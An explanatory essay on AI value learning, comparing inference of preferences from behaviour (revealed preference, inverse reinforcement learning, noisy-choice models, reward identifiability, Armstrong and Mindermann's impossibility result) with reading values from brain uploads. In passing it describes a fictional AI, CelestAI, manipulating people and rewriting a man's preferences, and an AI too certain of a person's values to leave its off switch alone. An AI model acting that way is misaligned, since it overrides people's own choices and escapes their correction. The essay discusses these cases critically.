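# Inferring Human Values from Behaviour or Reading Them from the Mind

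## What it means to infer values and what it means to read them

Value learning is the area of AI alignment research concerned with how an AI system could find out what people want, so that it can act for them without a programmer having to write it all down. In most of this work, the system infers what a person cares about from what she does and says. Some writers have proposed that a sufficiently advanced system could instead read her values directly from a complete working copy of her brain in software.

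Such a copy is usually called an upload, or a whole brain emulation. It is the extreme case of direct access, which means getting information about a mind from its inner workings instead of its behaviour. Brain recordings are a much weaker case. One much-discussed way to make an upload would be to freeze a brain, slice it into thin layers, record the neurons in each layer and how they connect, and load the record into a computer model that simulates how neurons behave. Nobody has done this with a human brain, so the claim about uploads and values is about what would be possible in principle. It appears in fiction, forum posts and theoretical writing on alignment.

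### The claim that an AI could see values

A fictional version is "Friendship Is Optimal", a story published in late 2012 by a writer using the name Iceman. Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony* from a studio whose head has built CelestAI, an AI whose only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI invents uploading and persuades nearly all of humanity to move into the game. According to the plot summary on the fan wiki TV Tropes, CelestAI has complete knowledge of an uploaded person's mind and understands exactly how the human brain works, so it can quantify how satisfying anything would be for that person.

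The story shows both ways of learning a person's values. Before people upload, CelestAI has to infer their values from the outside, using conversation and a great deal of psychology. For instance, it wins over a player named David by working on his lack of success in dating. After people upload, it can examine their minds directly. Even so, David, now a pony called Light Sparks, has doubts. He notices that the game awarded him four times as many points for an epiphany as for some particularly good sex, and wonders whether the epiphany really makes him four times happier.

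*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the fan fiction site FIMFiction, disputes that the story is a useful guide to AI, because no existing system resembles CelestAI. It argues that neither the Go program AlphaGo nor the language model GPT has a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is) of the kind the story assumes. This objection is about how engineers build AI systems, and even if it is entirely right, it doesn't settle whether a person's values can be seen in her brain.

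*a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi*, a story on the discussion site LessWrong, features an AI that maximises the utility of the people it deals with according to their own utility function, "inferred from their brain simulation". This AI still infers values, even though it can simulate the whole brain. Forum discussion also includes the more direct hope that the most likely way for a very powerful AI to steer by human values is to access them as the brain encodes them, either by learning to read neurons or through uploads.

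The direct-access claim is easy to confuse with a related idea in another forum post. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* offers uploading as an existence proof that a more capable agent can be in near-perfect alignment with a less capable one, at least in some cases. Someone could scan a human brain and run the copy faster than the original. The post allows that the copy might scheme against the original, for instance if the original made it work all the time. The copy acts on whatever values it has, so no second system needs to know what they are. The direct-access claim is more ambitious because it requires a separate AI to look into the copy and correctly work out what the person values.

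The theoretical text closest to the claim is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It proposes that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, and giving him A because he asked for it would not help him much.

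Yudkowsky writes that an AI's knowledge about a person "might include a complete readout of your brain-state", or else an approximate model of the person's mind. To infer Fred's volition, the AI combines this with other things it knows, such as where the diamond is, does "something complicated", and arrives at a construal of what Fred wants. Nobody, he writes, has a "little display" in the back of the neck that shows their volition. The essay therefore supports the direct-access claim less than one might expect, because even an AI with perfect data about the brain would still have to do nearly all the work of inferring what the person wants. The location of the diamond is not a fact about Fred's brain, so a scan could at best show that he wants the diamond and believes it is in box A. Concluding that he "wants box B" also requires a fact about the boxes and a rule for using it.

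### Russell's case for behaviour

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes the opposite approach. His book *Human Compatible* sets out three principles for beneficial machines, which Quanta Magazine reproduced in an article on his work. The machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior."

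Russell wants machines to learn human preferences because he thinks nobody can write them down. People asked what they want from a self-driving car will say that it should avoid collisions, but a car that does only this drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a drifting plastic bag. Russell's alternative is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which he developed in 1998 and later refined with Andrew Ng. An ordinary reinforcement learning system is given a reward function, which scores its actions, and looks for the behaviour that scores best, whereas an IRL system is given the behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it.

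Behaviour in this sense also includes answering a question or demonstrating a task on purpose. Russell's group has studied "assistance games", in which a human and a robot work together to find out what the human prefers. In one of these, the off-switch game, a robot called Robbie must decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for a human called Harriet. Suppose that, as far as Robbie knows, the room is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, so booking it is worth 10 on average. Doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet first and let her call the booking off. There is a 60% chance that she wants the room, in which case she gains 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she says no and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is more than the 10 Robbie can expect from booking without asking. Russell and his collaborators proved that, in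 general, Robbie does better to let Harriet decide unless it is completely certain what she would do.

The two routes differ in the exception to that result. An AI that could see Harriet's values would be in the position of the completely certain Robbie, with no reason of this kind to ask her anything or to leave its off switch alone. That would do little harm if its picture of Harriet were correct, but if the picture were wrong, the safeguard would be missing when she needed it. On the other hand, the arithmetic above assumes that Harriet's yes or no matches what the room is really worth to her, and people don't always judge their own interests well.

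Russell told Quanta Magazine that he sees two large difficulties in learning human preferences. The first is that human behaviour is so far from rational that it may be very hard to infer the preferences behind it. The second is that preferences change, both over a lifetime and from one mood to the next. For the second problem, he suggests that machines might learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which ways of changing one's preferences are acceptable.

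### Terms, with one person as the example

If a woman called Joan eats a packet of crisps every night but says she wishes she did not, an AI that does her shopping will have trouble deciding whether to buy crisps.

Joan's revealed preference is the ranking of options implied by her choices, assuming she chooses what she wants. She chooses crisps a few hundred times a year, so it ranks crisps above no crisps. Her stated preference, which is what she says she wants when asked, is the opposite. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after informed and unhurried thought, and it need not match either of the other two. Joan might learn that a small packet does her less harm than she feared and decide to stop feeling guilty rather than stop eating crisps. Or she might conclude that she would be glad to stop if someone else kept crisps out of the house. Fred's volition for box B is a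 very simple reflective preference, since he needs only one extra fact to reach it.

Her values are what she cares about for its own sake. These might include her health, a quiet half hour at the end of the day, and being someone who keeps her resolutions. The crisps may only be a means to the quiet half hour. People disagree about whether any preference ordering, even a reflective one, can represent values like these, so it is safer not to treat "values" and "preferences" as synonyms.

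The remaining terms come from the mathematics of decision-making. A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including those that never come up. Joan's policy covers evenings when there are crisps in the cupboard, rainy evenings when there are none, and evenings when her disapproving sister is staying. An observer sees only what she does on the evenings that actually occur. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is for the agent. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's skill, errors and biases.

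Modelling a person as a reward function and a planner lets us describe some of their choices as mistakes. Perhaps Joan's reward function gives a high number to crisps and her planner is competent, so she gets what she wants and her complaints don't reflect her values. Or perhaps it gives a higher number to an evening without crisps, and her planner fails to resist them at nine o'clock. She eats the crisps under both descriptions, and an impossibility theorem addresses how far behaviour alone can distinguish such descriptions. The split is also only a modelling device, and Joan's brain may not have one part that holds the numbers and another that acts on them. Expecting to find her reward function in a brain scan assumes that her brain contains one.

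### Three questions inside one claim

Anyone who says that an AI could see Joan's values once her brain is running as software is assuming that the data are sufficient, that the AI interprets them correctly, and that what it finds is what it ought to serve. Inferring her values from behaviour requires the same assumptions, but an upload makes the first seem so much more plausible that people tend to overlook the other two.

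The data are sufficient only if they could single out one answer, and a cleverer system cannot make up for data that could not. Quanta Magazine reports that a robot in Scott Niekum's lab at the University of Texas at Austin learns to lay tables by watching people. After one demonstration, it cannot tell whether forks go to the left of plates or always on that spot on the table, but a few more demonstrations settle it. In Joan's case, the question is whether observing more evenings would show what she values, and if not, whether the contents of her head would. An upload would record far more than any diary of her snacks but, as Fred's diamond shows, would not necessarily be complete.

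A system can have all the data it needs and still misinterpret them. Conscious Entities (2015), a blog on the philosophy of mind, distinguishes information about the brain from information in the brain. A map of every connection between Joan's neurons would be information about her brain, while the fact that she is sick of crisps would be information in it. The blog argues that people who discuss uploading and mind reading often confuse the two, which makes it seem that better scanners must eventually deliver both. The argument doesn't rule out getting from the first kind of information to the second, but somebody has to work out how. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he jokes that one could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of the leaves.

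Even a correct reading of someone's mind leaves open what the AI should do with it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also shows that Fred sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. The example stipulates that the hatred, the belief and the hope are all really Fred's, but the readout doesn't show which of them the AI should act on. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. A critic could accept everything in the readout and still ask why that other Fred's judgement should decide.

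"Friendship Is Optimal" presents a harder case because its AI, CelestAI, can alter the values it reads. Lars, an executive at the game studio, is miserable for his first month as an uploaded pony. He then learns that CelestAI could have changed his mind so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused the change if offered it at the start. He asks why CelestAI did not get him to want the change, and realises, as TV Tropes recounts the scene, that it has just done so. CelestAI makes the change at his request, and he enjoys being a pony from then on. It has satisfied the later Lars's preferences and overridden the earlier Lars's without misreading either. Russell's meta-preferences would help only if Lars had some that covered the case. *a tentative dialogue with a friendly boxed super agi* raises a similar problem. In a reply to a reader, its author concedes that the AI in the story is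 not aligned, although it serves each person's own utility function, and adds that it is unclear how anyone could have aligned it in the first place.

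## How an algorithm works out preferences from choices

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before anyone tried to program a computer to do it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on what people buy, without assumptions about how much pleasure they get from it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes this as reversing the older theory, in which a person's choices follow from her preferences, perhaps for whatever gives her more pleasure. In revealed preference theory the choices come first, and the preference ordering is only a formal way of representing them.

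### When a utility function fits

Some patterns of choice can't be represented this way. Samuelson's basic condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks option A when B is available never picks B when A is available. Joan, the nightly crisp-eater, would violate it if she took crisps one evening and fruit another, with both in the kitchen each time.

The weak axiom directly forbids reversals between two options. It can also rule out a cycle, such as crisps over fruit, fruit over chocolate and chocolate over crisps, but only if an observer sees enough choices. If Joan is offered all three at once, whatever she picks will contradict one of her earlier choices. If the observer never sees her choose among all three, the weak axiom may not rule out the cycle, and the theory needs a stronger condition that bans cycles of any length. When a finite set of options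 has no cycles, the observer can rank them and construct a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the options she chooses over others.

If Joan chooses crisps over fruit, a utility function can represent her choice by giving crisps 2 and fruit 1, or crisps 2,000 and fruit 1, because only the order matters. To measure how strong a preference is, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered choices between gambles. If Joan is indifferent between fruit for certain and a coin toss between crisps and plain crackers, then the utility of fruit is halfway between the utilities of the other two. Their theorem shows that anyone whose choices between gambles obey certain axioms acts as if she maximises the average value of some utility function. Even then the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*,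 Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace much of current AI practice to theorems of this kind, which seem to make it possible to derive what a person prefers, and how much, directly from what she chooses.

The economist Amartya Sen thought that this promise left out motive. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stayed silent and we inferred their preferences directly from their choices, we would conclude that each prefers the outcome of his own silence. But each may still want a short sentence and be following a moral code that tells him to act as if he didn't want one. *Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives* (Silva-Leander and Seth, 2017) later formalised part of Sen's critique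 in a model where choices come from unobservable self-interested and moral motives.

Joan's manners would cause the same trouble. When her sister is staying and there are two packets of crisps in the cupboard, Joan takes one. When there is only one packet, she leaves it for her sister and has fruit. This violates the weak axiom if the options are "crisps" and "fruit", but not if they are "the last packet", "a packet that isn't the last" and "fruit". Describing them the second way requires already knowing something about manners. An AI that only predicts what Joan will eat can perhaps ignore her reason for choosing fruit, but an AI that does her shopping needs to know it, because it could buy another packet so that she doesn't have to go without.

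### From choices to a reward function

Revealed preference theory in this simple form treats each choice separately, but many choices matter mainly because of what they lead to. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore starts with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions. It consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function, which IRL tries to infer.

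Joan's states might include an evening at home with a full cupboard, a morning when she wakes up feeling heavy and one when she wakes up feeling fine. Her evening actions are eating crisps and eating fruit. The observer is assumed to see what she eats and to know how likely each snack is to lead to each kind of morning.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) first described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. A policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it picks is at least as good as each alternative, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows. For a fixed policy, these values are weighted sums of the unknown rewards, with known weights, so each comparison between the chosen action and an alternative is a linear inequality. The reward functions that explain the behaviour are those that satisfy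 all the inequalities.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them, because no choice is then worse than any other. Many more plausible rewards satisfy them too. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which might like B or might dislike A. Ng and Russell added a criterion that the algorithm should pick a reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by a wide margin. This lets the algorithm produce an answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that people's real rewards have wide margins.

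An algorithm doesn't always need to find the right reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from other cars. A machine whose driving produces the same average total of each feature will earn the same reward whatever the weights are. This works for copying a driver, but it would be much less useful to an AI that had to do something for Joan that she has never done herself.

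Assuming that the expert is optimal also creates a difficulty. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review covering both economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) recount the objection that Brian Ziebart and colleagues made to margin methods. Those methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a margin, but real demonstrations are noisy, sometimes poor, and affected by things missing from the list of features. If Joan eats crisps on most evenings and fruit on the rest, a theory of perfect and fully observed choice implies that she is exactly indifferent between them.

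### Choices with noise in them

The usual remedy is to let better options be more likely instead of certain:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably a person picks what she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the option she values most. AI researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics.

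Suppose Joan picks crisps over fruit on 73 nights out of 100. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Under the model, this logarithm equals β times the difference in value between crisps and fruit. Her choices therefore fit a β of 1, with crisps worth about 1 more than fruit to her. They fit equally well with a β of 5 and crisps worth only about 0.2 more, which would mean she is better at acting on small differences.

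Watching her for longer only makes the estimate of the product more precise. After 100 nights, sampling error leaves a 95% range for the product of roughly 0.55 to 1.44. After 10,000 nights with the same proportion of crisps, the range shrinks to about 0.95 to 1.04. But no amount of this kind of data could determine β and the difference in value separately, a problem statisticians call a failure of identifiability.

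Despite this, the sizes of one person's preferences can still be compared to some extent. If Joan also picks fruit over plain crackers on 88 nights out of 100, the corresponding product is about 2, so the gap between fruit and crackers is twice the gap between crisps and fruit. This assumes that β is the same in both choices, which may not be true of Joan, and the problem gets considerably worse if nobody knows how rational she is.

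The formula also implies that the ratio of crisps to fruit stays the same whatever else is in the kitchen, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. This has a strange consequence if a second, identical brand of crisps is added to the cupboard. Each brand must now be 2.7 times as likely as fruit, so fruit nights fall from 27 in 100 to about 16, even though the new crisps are the same as the ones Joan already had. Models in which the noise is correlated across similar options avoid this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people depart from optimal choice in systematic ways that no setting of β captures.

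### The same formula in chatbots and economics

Developers who train a chatbot on human ratings usually show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The standard model of the ratings is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β × score of A) / [exp(β × score of A) + exp(β × score of B)]

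This is the noisy-choice formula with two options. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, the gap in scores is about 1 when β is fixed at 1, as for crisps and fruit. Only the gap affects the probability, so adding 50 to the score of every answer to a given prompt wouldn't change the fit. Comparisons within prompts therefore can't establish whether the best answer to one question is better than the best answer to another. The ratings generally come from many people, so the other 27% might come from people who consistently prefer B rather than from noise.

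Economists reached the same formula in a different way. Dynamic discrete choice models, which John Rust developed in the 1980s from Daniel McFadden's earlier work on single choices, assume that a person always picks the best option. They also assume that each time she chooses, every option's value includes a random amount that she knows and the economist doesn't. If those amounts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choices the economist observes follow the exponential formula exactly, with the spread of the hidden amounts in place of 1/β. Rawat and Rust show that these models and the maximum-entropy version of IRL are mathematically almost the same, although they developed independently.

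With a single repeated choice like Joan's, both accounts give the same probabilities, but they explain her choices differently. On the economists' account, she ate fruit on 27 nights because she wanted fruit on those nights. An early version of IRL by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir treats departures from the best action as errors. The difference would matter to Joan. If the fruit nights are errors, a helpful AI might stop buying fruit. If her tastes vary from night to night, it should keep both in the house.

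When choices have later consequences, the "value" in the formula is the reward now plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow. A typical algorithm guesses the weights in the reward function and predicts how a noisy chooser with that reward would behave. It then compares the prediction with the data, adjusts the weights and repeats. In maximum-entropy IRL, the adjustment is the difference between the feature totals in the data and those in the prediction, so if Joan eats more crisps than predicted, the weight on crisps goes up. The process stops when the totals match. Solving the whole decision problem for each guess takes a lot of computation, and much research in both fields tries to avoid it. A method by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data, then works back from them to the rewards.

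These methods work on real behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that a 360-million-parameter model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips improved route quality by 16–24%. Ziebart's group correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data not used to fit the model.

An application to Danish car taxes was more ambitious. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that there is almost no evidence from its history of what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Changing the tax could test the predictions about revenue and emissions. The conclusion that people would be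 better off is harder to test, because it assumes that the recovered preferences measure what is good for them.

### What remains unknown about a rational person

Suppose that Joan makes no mistakes beyond the noise in the formula, that β is known, and that the observer has unlimited data. For each state, the logarithm of the odds between two actions then gives the difference in their long-run values. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a reward function contains 30 unknown numbers. The behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, one too few for each state, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

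A reward function can fit a person's choices perfectly if it sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this reward function. For Joan, with β = 1, it gives crisps −0.31 and fruit −1.31, a difference of 1, and treats her as indifferent to whatever happens afterwards. This amounts to saying that people value doing whatever they tend to do. It can fit any policy that gives every action some chance, so a perfect fit is very poor evidence that an algorithm has found someone's values.

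Some of the missing information, such as the scale of Joan's rewards, doesn't matter much if an AI is acting only for her. Multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number leaves her best policy unchanged, so the AI can use any scale (and adjust β to match). It can't do this when dividing something between Joan and her sister, because then it has to compare the sizes of their gains.

Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless, provided that Joan's choices don't affect how long the process lasts. If she could end the evening by going to bed, an extra 10 points for each waking hour would keep her up. A related limitation is that a choice between crisps and fruit doesn't show whether the evening as a whole is a good one.

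Potential shaping is more troublesome. Ng and Russell described it in 1999 with Daishi Harada. Assign any number h to each state, then pay the agent the discounted h of the state it enters and charge it the h of the state it leaves:

new reward = old reward + γ × expected h(next state) − h(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a long series of decisions, the reward added on entering each state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. The remainder depends on the agent's starting state, which it can no longer change, so its choices stay the same.

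A small example shows why this can matter. Assume β = 1, no discounting, and that crisps always give Joan a heavy morning while fruit never does. She might value crisps 1 more than fruit and not mind heavy mornings, or she might value crisps 3 more than fruit while a heavy morning is worth −2 to her. In both cases the total value of choosing crisps is 1 higher, so she eats them on about 73 nights out of 100. The two descriptions differ by exactly a potential shaping, with h equal to 2 for a heavy morning and 0 elsewhere.

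Then a manufacturer brings out crisps that taste the same and don't cause heavy mornings. If Joan never minded those mornings, she'll still eat crisps on 73 nights out of 100. If she did mind, crisps are now ahead by 3, and she'll eat them on about 95. An AI with the wrong description would mispredict her behaviour and, more importantly, would wrongly treat the new crisps as not worth paying extra for.

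The ambiguity is harmless for comparing policies as long as the way actions lead to states and the discount factor stay fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, under these conditions, all the rewards in such a family give the same difference in value between any two policies. In the example, always eating the old crisps is better than always eating fruit by 1 under both descriptions. Recovering the exact reward becomes necessary when the environment or the discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself. This is a problem for learning human values, since people want powerful AI largely because it could change what is possible for them.

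The same failure occurs in robotics. Justin Fu and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A standard imitation method failed completely, because what it had learned depended on how the original body moved. Their own method, designed to separate the reward from the effects of the body, learned a new crawling gait. The proof that this separation works requires actions to have predictable effects and the reward to depend only on states. Neither condition generally holds for people, who may care about how they get somewhere as well as where they end up.

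An algorithm may also be unable to tell how much a person values states that never occur. If Joan's sister never visits, the data are compatible with any value Joan might place on a visit. An algorithm can estimate that value by assuming that similar states have similar rewards, but the estimate then comes from the assumption.

Economists often remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, typically doing nothing. This assumption supplies the one missing number per state. Rust's model of engine replacement, for example, sets one such reward to zero. In Joan's case, assuming that doing nothing is worth zero even on a heavy morning would select the description in which she doesn't mind heavy mornings. If she does mind them, the estimate would still fit every evening of crisps and fruit, but it would wrongly predict her choices when the new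 crisps arrived. Rawat and Rust call assumptions of this kind "far from innocuous".

### Better observations and better questions

It is often better to watch the person in a different environment. The new crisps distinguish between the two descriptions of Joan because they change what her choice leads to. More generally, Rawat and Rust report that observing an agent in two environments is enough to identify its reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two.

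*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an AI that acts for a human in a series of tasks. Whenever the AI surprises the human by acting worse than she would have, she demonstrates what it should have done. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. If the AI can choose the tasks and sees the human's full policy in each, it can identify her reward. If an adversary chooses the tasks, there is still a limit on how many times the AI has to surprise her. For instance, the adversary could keep setting tasks that never reveal some part of what the human cares about, but the AI would not need to know that part to do those tasks well.

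Demonstrations take people's time, so the choice of environments matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first cycles through the available environments, then requests demonstrations where they would add most to what it has already learned. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well. On a set of 100 mazes, a version without the initial cycling did as well after 20 demonstrations as simply rotating through the mazes did after 100.

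This version often selected unsolvable mazes for demonstrations. When every goal is out of reach, a noisy chooser has nothing to gain, so it wanders at random, which shows that it values all the squares it can reach equally. The equivalent for Joan would be watching what she does on an evening when there is nothing to eat.

Villin and colleagues also prove that if none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations don't reduce the resulting error in a new environment. Their demonstrators were simulated agents that followed the noisy-choice formula with a known β, in small environments that a computer can solve exactly. The results are good evidence that choosing environments carefully saves effort when the model of the demonstrator is right, but not that the model is right about people.

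Changing the environment can be impractical, so the alternative is to choose better questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes experiments in which a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She may carefully demonstrate how to avoid the laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. The robot's software estimates which features she neglected and discards what it had inferred about them. It then shows her pairs of movements and asks which she prefers, choosing each pair to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. After five questions in simulation, the rewards it learned scored 13.0% higher on average than those from standard active learning, and after ten they scored 11.3% higher.

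The same principle would help with Joan. Asking her again whether she wants crisps or fruit would mostly confirm a product that is already well estimated. Asking whether she would pay more for crisps that leave her feeling fine in the morning would be much more informative, because the answer depends on whether she minds heavy mornings.

Telling people what the robot is unsure about has mixed effects. In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues found that such explanations improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer. But one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the highlighted feature against the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about one feature alone give no information about how to weigh it against the rest.

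The researchers could also check whether the robot's answer was correct, because they had told participants to want the mug kept upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the human. An AI learning Joan's values would have no known answer to check against.

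## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person values

The methods described so far assume that Joan pursues what she values, apart from random noise. Real people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer who doesn't know how rational Joan is faces a much worse ambiguity about which of her actions reflect her values and which are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; published at NeurIPS 2018) argues that neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations removes this ambiguity.

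Suppose an observer already knows Joan's whole policy and how her environment works. It can predict her perfectly, so watching her can't teach it anything more. Its only remaining task is to divide the policy into a reward function, which describes what Joan wants, and a planner, which describes how well or badly she pursues it. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that policy.

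### Every reward function fits

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. To prove this for Joan's policy, we can choose the planner that outputs it whatever reward function it receives, whether that function values crisps or nothing but paperclips. So even complete knowledge of her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. It rules out only planners that could never produce her policy, such as one that picks fruit whatever the reward.

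Watching Joan in new environments doesn't help here, although it did with potential shaping. Crisps that cause no heavy mornings could distinguish between two descriptions of Joan only because both assumed that she follows the noisy-choice formula. A planner that ignores its reward function can also match whatever she does with the new crisps.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The premises an observer would need, which they call normative assumptions, are beliefs about which reward functions are likely or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply them. One example is "People mostly do what they want." *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the related complaint that IRL treats facts about how people behave as specifications for how an AI should behave.

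Reasoning with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. To judge from Joan's behaviour how likely she is to value crisps, the observer has to know how likely she would be to behave this way if she valued them. That depends on which planners are likely, and the observer has to assume this from the start.

An AI that must act for Joan might still hope to find a cautious policy that does reasonably well whatever her reward function is. A theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for AI systems with corrupted reward signals, limits how well this can work. Regret is the value that the AI could have achieved for Joan minus the value it does achieve. For any policy π that the AI might follow:

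max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R)

Under some reward function R, the AI's policy is at least half as bad as the worst that any policy could be under any reward function. The AI can't rule out R, because Joan's behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

Any reward function has an exact opposite, under which the worst possible result becomes the best. Under the original, the AI's regret is the distance between its result and the best possible result. Under the opposite, it is the distance between its result and the worst possible result under the original. The two distances add up to the full range from worst to best, so at least one of them must be half the range or more.

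Suppose an evening with crisps is worth 1 to Joan and an evening with fruit is worth −1, or the reverse. An AI that buys only crisps has a regret of 0 per evening if she wants crisps and 2 if she wants fruit. If it alternates between them, its average regret is 1 in either case. No shopping policy can get the worst-case average below 1, which is half the regret of always buying the wrong snack.

The theorem covers the worst case but doesn't show that it is likely. Most people would find it far more plausible that Joan likes crisps than that she hates them and is extremely bad at avoiding them. An obvious remedy is to have the AI prefer simpler explanations.

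### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor, usually rescues learning from results of this kind. Infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, but "add 2 each time" is simpler than nearly all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. They then construct three absurd pairs of planner and reward function that are about as simple as any compatible pair could be. Applied to Joan, they are:

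- **Indifferent planner, zero reward.** Joan wants nothing at all, and her planner produces her policy anyway.
- **Greedy planner, reward for whatever she does.** In each state, the action Joan takes is worth 1 and the alternatives are worth 0. Her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so she always gets exactly what she wants.
- **Anti-greedy planner, penalty for whatever she does.** The action Joan takes is worth −1 and the alternatives are worth 0. Her planner picks the action with the lowest reward, so she hates everything she does and never fails to do it.

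These pairs are short because they are easy to build from any other compatible pair. A program can run that pair to get Joan's policy and then add a few lines of code. A reward of zero takes almost no code, and a greedy planner is little more than a loop that compares actions. If the shortest compatible pair took a million bits and the extra code took 200, none of the absurd pairs would take more than 1,000,200 bits.

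A similar trick works on whichever pair describes Joan correctly. If that pair has reward function R and planner p, we can define a planner −p that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and passes the result to p. When given −R, −p passes R to p, which produces Joan's policy as before. A program that describes Joan as having exactly opposite values is therefore at most slightly longer than the correct one. An AI that served −R would work against everything she cares about.

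These results depend on the programming language. The proofs cover languages that can express operations such as "reverse the sign" briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and all other pairs have very long codes, and Occam's razor would immediately favour the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, though one designed around the right answer is plainly unreasonable.

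They conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair (the one that fits human judgements about rationality) is more complex than the absurd ones. The conjecture matters because, in the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so being even 200 bits longer gives an explanation a far lower prior. If the reasonable pair were the shortest way to generate Joan's policy, the absurd pairs would have to contain it, or something as long, so they would be longer and the razor would reject them. It would still be hard to use the razor to separate the reasonable pair from its negative, because which of the two is a few symbols shorter may depend on the language they are written in.

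One argument for the conjecture is that human error is complicated. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description of a person would have to include the size of this bias for each kind of purchase, along with all her other biases. The absurd pairs contain almost no such detail, and in the greedy pair, for instance, she never makes a mistake.

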